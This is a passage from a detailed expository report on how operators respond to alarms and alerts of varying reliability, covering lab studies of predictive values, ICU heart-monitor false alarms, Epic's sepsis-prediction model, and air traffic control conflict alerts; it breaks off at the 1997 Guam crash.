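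Students who knew only the overall accuracy scored almost as well as those who knew the predictive values. That is unlikely to hold when the danger is rare. At the experiment's base rate of 30%, the better detector's accuracy of 90% lay between its PPV of 78% and its NPV of 97%, so it was a tolerable substitute for both. The cargo scanner's accuracy of 95%, however, is far above its PPV of 15%. The experiment had no uninformed group, so it can't show whether learning the error rates was worse than learning nothing.

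Earlier experiments that Du and colleagues summarize mostly fit this pattern. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested an aid that helped participants tell friendly soldiers from enemies. Its "friendly" label was always right, but a soldier it labelled "unknown" could be friendly, hostile or neutral. Telling half the participants the PPV improved their trust and reliance. The PPV probably helped because the label "unknown" doesn't show how likely it is that the person ahead is an enemy. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) found that participants supervising four drones chose better strategies and performed better when they knew how often the drones identified targets correctly.

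Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), by contrast, gave participants something close to a hit rate, telling them that an automatic monitor would correct "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of faults. Neither trust nor performance seemed to improve compared with participants in a previous study, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison between groups in one experiment.

### Percentages and counts

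An operator who has only the error rates must find the base rate and then apply Bayes' rule. Du and colleagues warn that even if she finds the base rate, she may commit the base-rate fallacy or confuse the hit rate with the PPV.

The same facts are easier to use as counts. A reader of the simulated mammograms could have received three percentages. A cancer is present in 6% of images, the program marks 83% of cancers, and it draws a box on 25% of healthy images. To find out what a box means, she would have to calculate:

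(0.06 × 0.83) / (0.06 × 0.83 + 0.94 × 0.25) = about 17%

Alternatively, she could have read that 12 of every 200 images show a cancer, that the program marks 10 of these cancers, and that it also draws 48 boxes where there is no cancer. She could then have seen that 10 of the 58 boxes are right. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. These counts make the calculation easier because they already include the base rate, so nobody has to remember to multiply by it, and because they show the false alerts next to the true ones.

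Du and colleagues cite Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), among others, for the finding that people draw more accurate conclusions from natural frequencies than from probabilities. Du and colleagues used percentages and recommend comparing the two formats in a task like theirs. The format may be one reason students did so badly with the hit and correct-rejection rates, but counts of hits and correct rejections would still have been useless without the base rate.

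Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) again used the task of telling friends from enemies, and varied how the display showed the aid's predictive values. The values appeared as a pie chart or a random mesh, and were either integrated with other information or separate from it. Participants used the aid more appropriately with the mesh than with the pie chart, and with integrated displays than with separate ones.

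### People who knew the PPV and still matched it

People can understand an alarm's PPV and still respond badly. The evidence comes from *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), which describes four experiments with 256 participants. The first appears to be the chemical-plant experiment from the previous section, since its 56 participants, five PPVs and procedure all match. The 2014 paper adds that, after practice, the experimenters showed every participant a table with the true numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences. Even after using the alarm and seeing these numbers, participants still answered a share of alarms close to the PPV.

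The paper also reports individual differences that the group averages hid. Of the 35 participants whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of the alarms in the last block, three answered nearly all of them, and 16 answered some and ignored others. This last group answered more alarms than matching would predict, with average response rates of 20%, 47% and 66% at PPVs of 10%, 30% and 50%.

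So the averages partly came from mixing people who ignored nearly every alarm with people who did not. But nearly half of these 35 participants followed a mixed strategy, which could not beat whichever was better, answering every alarm or answering none. They knew the PPV, so ignorance of it can't explain their choice. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these participants were reluctant to ignore an alarm. Of the 21 people with a PPV of 70% or 90%, 16 did adopt the best policy and answered almost every alarm.

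Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm when they cannot check alarms and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. Airlines already do this for collision-avoidance alarms in the cockpit. The person who writes such a rule needs to know the PPV and how much harm misses and false alarms cause, but the pilot only has to follow it.

### Letting operators check an alarm

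In the other three experiments, participants again saw the table of outcomes first, but they could also check the contents of a container before deciding. Manzey and colleagues call the information from this check "alarm validity information". It shows whether a particular alarm is true, whereas an error rate describes the detector in general.

In the second experiment, with 80 participants, a check took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. Ignoring alarms almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, participants checked nearly all of them, and no participant ignored 90% or more of them. Participants responded correctly to 98% of alarms when the PPV was 10%, but to only 87% when it was 90%, because those with the more reliable alarm often followed it without checking.

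Checking alarms left participants less time to order chemicals. In the three groups with the lowest PPVs, they sent an average of about 61 correct orders per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment. At 1.5 points per order, that was a loss of about 21 points. At a PPV of 10%, a block had about four true alarms, and checking earned only 16 points more than ignoring every alarm, before subtracting the points lost on orders. These participants would probably have scored slightly higher by ignoring every alarm. At a PPV of 30%, checking earned about 56 points more, so it was well worth the time. If a faulty container had been truly dangerous, checking would have been right even at a PPV of 10%.

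In the third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds, which changed participants' behavior little. Adding another task in the fourth experiment had more effect. At a PPV of 10%, participants now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored over 90% of them. At 70%, they usually obeyed the alarms without checking. At 30%, they still checked most often.

Workload also affected how often participants checked when the alarm was silent. In the second experiment, they checked almost no silences when the NPV was 98% and about 40% when it was 93%. With the extra task, they checked only about 9% at an NPV of 93%, even though the alarm's predictive values had not changed. An organization that tests its disclosures on staff with time to spare may therefore overestimate how much busy staff will use them.

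### Graded alarms

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm in 1988. It uses different signals for weaker and stronger evidence. For example, the earlier detector, with a d-prime of 3, a threshold of 2 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, could issue a "warning" for scores above 4 and a "caution" for scores between 2 and 4.

| Signal | True alerts per million cases | False alerts per million cases | PPV |
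|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 159 | 32 | 83% |
| Caution | 683 | 22,700 | 2.9% |
| Single alarm for both | 841 | 22,700 | 3.6% |

The detector catches the same dangers as before, but the operator can now give her full attention to about 190 strong alerts. She can deal with the cautions according to how much time she has and how much harm a miss would do.

Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays*, compared graded and ordinary alarms with 40 students in a simple flight simulator. The students kept the aircraft level, managed its fuel and decided which engine alarms to look into. The researchers scored how well the students distinguished true alarms from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 appears to mean no better than chance. When the probability of a malfunction was 10%, students with a graded alarm scored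 0.77 and those with an ordinary one scored 0.51. When it was 90%, both groups scored 0.50, apparently because they looked into every alarm.

That is a large benefit in the more realistic condition, but the experiment was small and published in a student journal, and the paper wrongly reports one of its other tests as significant. The graded alarm did not change the students' overall tendency to respond, but it helped them respond to the right alarms, which a single PPV for all alarms could not have done.

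Changing the wording of an alert without grading it is less helpful. In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), 152 students searched mammograms, and a program displayed "Cancer Present" beside some of the images for some students and "Cancer Likely" for others. The message appeared on 110 images, 20 of which had a cancer, so its PPV was 18% with either wording. Some students also saw a reassuring message on all the other images.

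Students relied too much on the program with both wordings, but they missed fewer cancers with the definite wording ("present") than with the tentative one ("likely"), provided that images without an alert carried no message. Patterson and Kunar knew from earlier work that readers searched more thoroughly after learning that a program was fallible, which might have suggested that the tentative wording would help. But "likely" was hardly more accurate than "present" for an 18% chance, and students could not learn from either word how often the program erred.

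### Confidence in each case

A confidence score can give an operator information about the specific case in front of her, unlike an average error rate. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found that people calibrated their trust better when they saw a system's changing confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability, according to *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023).

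Fukuchi and Yamada asked people to read 60 images of distorted letters and numbers, or hand them to an AI that read half of them correctly. The AI had trained on two of the four kinds of image and was better at those, so users could also learn where it failed. The researchers showed 151 people the AI's confidence scores for a random selection of images, ranging from none to all of them. The fewer scores people saw, the worse they were at choosing which images to hand over.

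Another 52 people used a program that predicted when a confidence score would improve the user's choice and showed it only then. These people chose about as well with few scores as with many. This is encouraging because it suggests that a system can show operators fewer scores without making their choices worse, but the two groups took part in separate experiments. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed questions about the instructions, about 40% of those they recruited. Staff who find a confidence score hard to understand may not benefit in the same way.

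People can also stop noticing a number that is always there. Fukuchi and Yamada describe an earlier experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which participants kept relying too much on the system even though a reliability indicator stayed on the screen. An additional signal that prompted them to reconsider was effective.

Showing people probabilities does not always help. Fletcher, Bartlett and colleagues (2017) added rings to simulated sonar returns to show how likely each return was to be a target, but Du and colleagues report that participants became no better at telling targets from noise. A confidence score is also useful only if it falls when the detector is likely to be wrong.

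Explaining a system's limits in advance may add little, and seems to be a weak substitute for information about the case at hand. In the melanoma experiment, Ventura and colleagues told everyone the software's overall accuracy. After allowing for differences in background, they found that the introduction about distorted photographs affected how closely trust matched performance on only three of six performance measures. The particular cases that participants saw explained about 31% of the variation in this match, and the introductions about 3%.

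### Which disclosures helped, and with what

| What participants received | Study | What changed | What did not clearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Knocton and colleagues | Higher trust, steadier readiness to report mines | Detection of mines |
| Hit rate | Kunar and colleagues | More false reports, lower sensitivity | Missed cancers |
| PPV and NPV, compared with hit and correct-rejection rates | Du and colleagues | More reliance on silence, better steering, more points | Trust, compliance, detection of threats |
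| PPV of an "unknown" label | Wang, Jamieson and Hollands | Better trust and reliance | |
| A way to check each alarm | Manzey and colleagues | Far fewer ignored alarms, but less time for other work | |
| Graded alarms | Clark and Bustamante | Better choice of alarms when malfunctions were rare | Overall tendency to respond |
| Confidence in each case | Fukuchi and Yamada | Better choice of tasks to hand over | |
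| Limits of the software | Ventura and colleagues | Match between trust and performance, on some measures | Overall trust in the system |

Telling people the error rates helped most clearly when they had more than one task. A drone operator or pilot who knows which signals need attention can spend the rest of her time on other tasks. For people whose only task was to search images, learning one error rate did not measurably improve detection. They were going to look at every image anyway, and they could not use a fixed percentage to decide which images to search more carefully.

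Higher trust is a poor sign that a disclosure has worked. Trust rose among the mine hunters, who did not detect more mines, and stayed the same among drone operators who earned more points. A hospital or police force that tests a new disclosure should measure missed dangers, needless responses and the time left for other work.

These results support a weaker version of the claim about error rates. Someone has to know the error rates and the base rate to calculate a PPV in advance, but that person doesn't have to be the operator. Operators did better with predictive values, a graded signal or a way to check the alert than with the error rates that developers usually publish. None of these experiments compared a group that received both error rates and the base rate with a group that received nothing, so they don't show how well people can do the calculation themselves.

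## Hospital alarms and predictive alerts in service

The researchers in those experiments knew which alarms were false because they had set them up. On a hospital ward, someone has to determine this afterwards by comparing each alarm with other evidence about the patient. Research teams have done this for heart monitors and sepsis-prediction software, and their results depend heavily on what they counted.

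### A month of alarms in five intensive care units

In San Francisco, Drew and colleagues measured how often each type of heart-rhythm alarm was true, but they recorded far more alarms than they could check. In March 2013, the monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

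The nurse scientists checked 12,671 of these alarms using a written protocol. For an asystole alarm, they looked for a heartbeat in all seven leads and a pulse in the signals from the oxygen sensor and any arterial pressure line. They counted the alarm as true if arterial pressure had fallen to nearly zero or the medical record showed a cardiac arrest at that moment, and as false if they saw a heartbeat or a steady pulse. An alarm that lasted over a minute with no record of a collapse also counted as false, because they assumed staff would have noticed a heart that had stopped for that long. Pairs of checkers independently rated 300 alarms and agreed on 95% of them, and 15 of the 12,671 alarms remained undecided.

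False alarms were common even among patients other than the one with a weak signal, who produced nearly half of the checked alarms. If all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms must also have been false to give the overall figure of 88.8%.

The checkers did not search the periods without alarms for arrhythmias that the monitors had missed, so the study gives a PPV for each type of alarm but no hit rate.

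### Why the alarms were false

Loose or dried-out electrodes caused few of these false alarms. The checkers rated the signal as poor in only about 9% of them. Brief movements were a more common cause. Brushing teeth, for example, can produce a pattern that looks like a dangerous rhythm in most leads.

The software also contributed to the false alarms. In 91% of the false asystole alarms that the researchers checked for this, a heartbeat was visible in at least one lead, so software that used every lead could have found it. The American standard requires monitors to ignore waves smaller than 0.15 millivolts, so that they don't count the small wave from the heart's upper chambers as a beat when the lower chambers have stopped. Drew and colleagues report that manufacturers set a higher threshold, such as 0.5 millivolts, which gives extra protection against missing a real standstill but causes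 more false alarms in patients with weak signals.

Some errors came from how staff had set up the monitors. Software can mistake beats triggered by a pacemaker for an abnormal rhythm unless a nurse switches on a special mode, and nurses had done so for only a third of the patients with pacemakers. The hospital had also set the monitors to beep for accelerated ventricular rhythm, whereas the manufacturer's default was a silent message. This rhythm is fairly slow, patients tolerate it well, and guidelines advise against treating it. It triggered 4,361 alarms, more than any other type the researchers checked, and 95% of them were false. The hospital silenced these alarms after the study, but that removed only about 1% of the audible alarms.

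### False alarms and true alarms that need no action

One patient with persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, set off 15,296 alarms for the irregular rhythm and 15,433 for a fast heart rate. The patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, at or just above the hospital's default limit of 130. Nobody changed the settings, so the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. These alarms seem to have been mostly true, but they gave the staff no new information. Raising the heart-rate limit to 150 would have stopped many of them, but a better sensor would not have helped.

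Reviews often give a single figure for false and needless alarms. Jacques and Williams (2016) write in *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue* that 80% to 99% of heart-monitor alarms are "false or clinically insignificant". *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* gives 85% to 99% for both kinds together in intensive care. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives 86% to 99.5% but calls all of these alarms false.

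In a study at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, researchers filmed 551 hours of care and counted 11,745 alarms. Almost all were valid, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), but only 50, or less than 1%, were actionable, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. How well the monitors performed therefore depends on which alarms are counted as correct. Nurses need the actionable share to decide whether to leave another patient, while engineers need the valid share to decide whether to redesign the sensor.

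### Whether earlier alarms slow nurses down

In the Philadelphia films, nurses also took an adjusted median of 10.4 minutes to respond, but they responded to the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average. They were evidently good at telling which alarms mattered, even though only about one in 235 needed action. A few responses to critical alarms could still have been dangerously slow, since the one-minute figure is an average.

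According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, these nurses responded fastest when they were early in a shift, had less than a year's experience, had only one patient, were answering an alarm for a lethal rhythm, or had already responded to an alarm that needed intervention. Slower responses late in a shift are consistent with fatigue, but the other differences have more than one explanation. Experienced nurses may have become desensitized, or they may have learned which alarms can wait. Nurses also have good reason to hurry when a patient has already needed help, because that patient is more likely to be in danger again.

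The same problem affects any study that compares response times with the number of earlier alarms, such as *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015). A nurse who has heard many needless alarms may respond slowly because she is worn out, because she has correctly learned that this patient's alarms mean little, or because a busy shift causes both the alarms and the delays. *Acceptability, feasibility, and cost of using video to evaluate alarm fatigue* (MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues, 2017), by members of the same group, describes the causes of nurses' response times as still poorly understood.

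In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) collected 396,011 alarms from two months at three Swedish emergency departments and measured how long staff took to confirm each one on the monitor. About 86% were technical alarms, such as those for a loose sensor. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm severe alarms about a patient's condition and 132 seconds to confirm milder ones.

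Staff took longer to confirm alarms in hours with more alarms, especially when the alarms were milder. Technical alarms rose from about 100 an hour at 5 a.m. to 350 in the afternoon. By the study's estimates, 250 extra alarms an hour would add about two seconds to the median confirmation time for severe alarms and 52 seconds for milder ones. Staff seem to have prioritized urgent alarms and let the others wait, roughly as laboratory participants did when slow responses were reasonable.

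These times record when somebody pressed a button, which may not be when somebody assessed the patient. The researchers also could not tell which alarms were false, so they could not test whether false alarms caused the delays. Their interviews with 20 staff suggest another cause of delay, which would remain even if every alarm were true. Almost everyone thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms, and one physician said that colleagues may leave an alarm because they assume it is somebody else's problem.

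### Surveys and deaths

Questionnaires are an easier way to study alarm fatigue. Lewandowska, Mędrzycka-Dąbrowska and colleagues (2023), in *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*, surveyed 400 Polish nurses. In a Brazilian survey, *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, 92 of 200 invited staff took part, and those who found alarms a burden may have been more willing to answer. Such surveys can show how staff feel about alarms, but they are weak evidence about missed alarms because nurses cannot report alarms they never noticed.

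Investigations of deaths start with the harm and look back at the alarms that preceded it. Drew and colleagues describe a widely reported death in 2010 at a prestigious US medical center. The patient's monitor gave several alarms for a low heart rate before a cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. They may well be right, but staff would also have no memory of the alarms if they had been out of earshot.

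The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued an alert about alarm safety in 2013 and made it a national goal the following year. The Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, have both attributed deaths to alarm fatigue. Reports of deaths show that the danger is real, but they are a poor basis for estimating its size because they leave out ignored alarms that did no harm and deaths that nobody connected with an alarm. Nobody can calculate the risk of ignoring an alarm without knowing how many alarms staff ignored in total.

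### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released software that calculates a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes using a patient's records. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Unlike a heart monitor, the software warns of sepsis that may not have begun, so staff often can't check an alert by looking at the patient.

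*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had a hit rate of 33% and a PPV of 12% at an alert threshold of 6. For 1,000 stays, these rates imply roughly the following counts.

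| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis** | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| **No sepsis** | 169 | 761 | 930 |
| **Total** | 192 | 808 | 1,000 |

The software flagged about eight patients for each case it found, which alone would not make it useless. Its greater weakness was that an alert carried little information. The likelihood ratio of an alert was only about 1.8, so an alert raised the probability of sepsis from 7% to 12%. The absence of an alert lowered it to 6%. Andrew Wong, the study's first author, told MedCity News (2021) that the model offered minimal benefit beyond usual clinical practice.

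MedCity News also reported that the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time. This misreads the model's area under the ROC curve (AUC), which was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On the counts above, the model classified about 78% of patients correctly, and software that never alerted would have classified about 93% correctly.

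The AUC was much lower than Epic had reported. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, but that its analysis was not wrong. A billing code shows that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay, but not whether the alert came before the doctors had noticed it. Dutta and colleagues note that another independent team, which also used diagnosis codes, found an AUC of 0.83.

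Timing mattered because the model's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the patient's score, so the model's measured accuracy would partly reflect the doctor's own suspicion. Dutta and colleagues report that when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The developer's figure was truthful, but it didn't measure how well the model identified sepsis before doctors began treating it, which is what hospital staff needed to know.

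### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the retrained version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold that gave a hit rate of 60%.

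| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold | False-positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version was better than the original at every site. At the same hit rate, the original's PPV was 7% to 14%. A separate test also matched Epic's own figures this time. Epic had reported a PPV of 14% to 20% at a hit rate of 60%, and Dutta and colleagues found 20% at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group.

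A hospital could still get very poor results by copying another hospital's settings. A cutoff score of 14 in Michigan gave the same hit rate as a cutoff of 37 at Emory. Oregon and Emory had similar PPVs even though Oregon's false-positive rate was twice as high, because sepsis was nearly twice as common in Oregon.

The 60% hit rate excludes patients for whom the software could not produce a reliable score. The software needs a blood count, and in Michigan 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within the first hour, before a result was available. If they count as misses, the hit rate in Michigan was at most about 42%. An emergency department nurse who is reassured by the absence of an alert needs to know that the software may not yet be able to score the patient reliably.

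Error rates also varied with age. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues used 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals to test the version without local retraining, with a threshold of 25.

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Hit rate | False-positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 0.8% | 23% |
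| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 9% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32% | 14% |

Alerts about the oldest patients were less likely to be correct than alerts about the youngest, even though sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group, because that group's false-positive rate was 40 times as high.

### What counts as a true sepsis alert

Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently for more than five months and compared its scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The PPVs below are for thresholds that balanced hits against false alarms.

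| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health monitoring | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

All three rows cover the same software and patients. SEP-1 gave the highest AUC but a much lower PPV than Sepsis-3, partly because fewer patients met its criteria. A nurse reading a brochure that quoted only the AUC would learn almost nothing about how often to expect a correct alert.

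Sepsis-3, which the four-system study also used, counts a case only if staff ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone overlooked would therefore count as not having sepsis, and a correct alert about that patient would count as false. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that later make the alert count as true. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this second problem in their 2026 study, but they found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version arrived.

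The results also depend on whether researchers count patients or alerts. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, a PPV of 14.5% means that about one in seven flagged patients developed sepsis. But the software recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and the same patient may cross the threshold many times. When the researchers took hourly readings and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the PPV was 4%. At that rate, staff would face 24 false alerts for each true one, instead of six. In the four health systems, there were 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

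Both counts are correct. The per-patient figure is relevant when an alert puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, but the per-alert figure is closer to what a doctor experiences when each alert calls her to the bedside.

Hospitals can mute repeat alerts for some hours, and the four-system study recommends doing so. Muting reduces interruptions but cannot make the remaining alerts more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute lowered the AUC per prediction from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early alerts silenced later ones that came closer to the onset of sepsis. This might do little harm if staff kept watching the patient after the early alert, but if they dismissed it, they would get no second warning closer to onset.

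It is less clear whether these alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues describe one before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after alerts based on Epic's model were introduced. That study identified sepsis by billing codes, and greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment did not improve. The four-system study did not measure the effect on deaths.

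### Programs that cut the number of alarms

Hospitals can cut monitor alarms quickly by widening the limits or making the monitor wait before it sounds. Jacques and Williams cite a study by Welch in which an oxygen limit of 88% and a 15-second delay reduced alarms by more than 80%. They also describe a hospital where an alarm committee and broad staff training cut critical alarms by 43%. They do not report whether staff missed more emergencies after either change. Drew and colleagues cite Welch's estimate that lengthening a delay from 5 to 15 seconds would cut alarms by 70%, but they note that it was calculated from stored data, with no information on what happened to patients.

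*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* gives similar estimates for three types of alarm.

| Alarm and change of limit | New limit alone | 10-second delay alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen, 90% to 88% | 30% fewer | 42% fewer | 55% fewer |
| Low systolic blood pressure, 80 to 75 mmHg | 68% fewer | 11% fewer | 72% fewer |
| Slow heartbeat, 40 to 35 a minute | 8% fewer | 55% fewer | 97% fewer |

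The study calls these figures hypothetical maximums. The calculation removes an alarm at an oxygen level of 90% when the limit moves to 88%, but the patient's level might have kept falling and set off the alarm anyway. The study also calls the safety of the new limits debatable.

Counting the alarms that stop by themselves has a similar weakness. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, 67% of the lower-priority oxygen alarms ended without anyone silencing them. The stored data could not show whether the baby had recovered unaided or a nurse had turned up the oxygen. If a nurse had turned it up, a program that removed the alarm as a nuisance would have removed a useful warning.

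Better electrode care carries less risk because it doesn't hide real changes in the patient. Jacques and Williams recommend preparing the skin properly and changing electrodes daily. In San Francisco this could have prevented only a small share of the false heart-rhythm alarms, since few had a poor signal. It might be more effective against technical alarms, which made up most of the Swedish total. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which skin preparation and adjusted limits reduced heart-related alarms by 9% to 50%.

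Reducing the number of alarms may not end alarm fatigue. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) changed an intensive care unit's default alarm settings and trained its nurses, and concluded in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* that the two measures together were not enough.

In the San Francisco records, excluding the patient with the implanted device, 143 of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia were for episodes shorter than 10 seconds. A proposed 10-second delay would have prevented those 143 alarms, and the monitor would still have sounded for all 12 episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds. A 30-second delay would have been far more dangerous, because all 12 were life-threatening.

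Twelve episodes are too few to show that a change is safe. Suppose a new setting caused the monitor to miss one such episode in 20. If the episodes were independent, a hospital with 12 in a month would have a 54% chance of having no misses, and could easily conclude that it had reduced its alarms safely. Over a year with 144 episodes, the monitor would almost certainly miss at least one, but the hospital would find out only if somebody searched the stored signals for emergencies that had set off no alarm.

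## Air traffic control, tornado warnings and computer security

Radar tracks show whether an aircraft had begun to turn or climb before an alert appeared. This makes air traffic records more informative than a nurse's response time, which shows when she reacted to an alarm but not whether she already knew about the problem. Researchers have used these records to look for the cry-wolf effect, seen in laboratory studies, in which people respond less to alarms that are often false.

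### Controllers who act before the alert

Air traffic controllers in the United States get a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft are about to get closer than the rules allow. They get a low-altitude warning when an aircraft is, or soon will be, too close to the ground. Both alerts appear on the radar display, and in some facilities they also make a sound.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. For each alert they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long the change took, and whether the two aircraft came too close. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Unlike the participants in the simulated chemical plant, controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more of the true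 ones or answer them later. Their aircraft did not come too close more often either.

The tracks also suggest why. Controllers often responded before the alert appeared, because their job is to watch the same aircraft as the software. A controller who has already seen a conflict and turned one of the aircraft doesn't need to decide whether to believe the alert, so earlier false alerts can hardly affect her response.

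This also limits what the study can show about trust. A controller's opinion of an alert makes much difference only when she has overlooked the conflict. Such cases are a minority, so a cry-wolf effect confined to them could be hard to detect. With five facilities, the study also has only five false-alert rates to compare, and the facilities may differ in traffic and staffing. Alerts in this system are true about half the time, and some operators have to deal with much less reliable systems.

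### Three figures for useless alerts

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, commissioned a larger study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) compared automation records with voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings. The alerts came from five en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports, and 17 terminal facilities, which handle them near airports.

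| Type of alert | No response, en route | No response, terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert | 62% | 44% |
| Low-altitude warning | 91% | 61% |

None of the alerts that controllers left unanswered led to an operational error, the official term for letting aircraft get closer than the rules allow. When controllers did act, they did so before the alert about two-thirds of the time. About a third of the conflict alerts were so brief that the controller must have already dealt with the problem, or it had gone away by itself.

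Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts and 87% to 97% of low-altitude warnings were a nuisance, valid by the software's rules but giving the controller no useful information. The estimate seems to count both the alerts that got no response and those that came after the controller had acted. Controllers did not respond to 62% of en route conflict alerts and had already acted before about two-thirds of the other 38%, which adds up to 87%.

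A later paper by the same team, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), used the same percentages but counted only alerts without a response as unnecessary, which lowers the figure for en route conflict alerts to 62%. Depending on the definition, 47% of these alerts are false, 62% are unnecessary or 87% are a nuisance. The 87% figure includes real conflicts that the software detected correctly but too late to help. Better sensors would not remove those alerts, but software that took into account the controller's latest instructions might.

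Counting every unanswered alert as a nuisance would be a mistake if controllers ignored some because they no longer trusted the system. The lack of operational errors among the unanswered alerts, of which there were at least about 375, is only partly reassuring. Even if one unanswered alert in 125 led to an error, a sample of 375 would have a 5% chance of including no errors, and a national system produces far more alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues warn that so many nuisance alerts may desensitize controllers, but they did not compare facilities to test this. Their study also may not be independent of Wickens's study, which found no cry-wolf effect. They thank Wickens as a collaborator, and the five facilities in his study may be the same as the five en route centers in theirs.

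A more extreme case comes from West Africa. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed all 315 conflict alerts that one upper-airspace system produced over 11 months, about one a day, and judged 313 of them false. That is a PPV of 0.6%. It also reports that controllers there anticipated conflicts using other alerts, which were accurate, such as those for aircraft leaving their planned route or assigned height. If a system gives its accurate and inaccurate alerts the same sound, as the San Francisco heart monitors did, controllers who have learned to disregard the conflict alert might disregard the others too.

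### The silenced warning on Guam

Early on August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill about three miles short of the airport on Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The captain had descended too early in rain and darkness, while the part of the landing system that guides descent was out of service.

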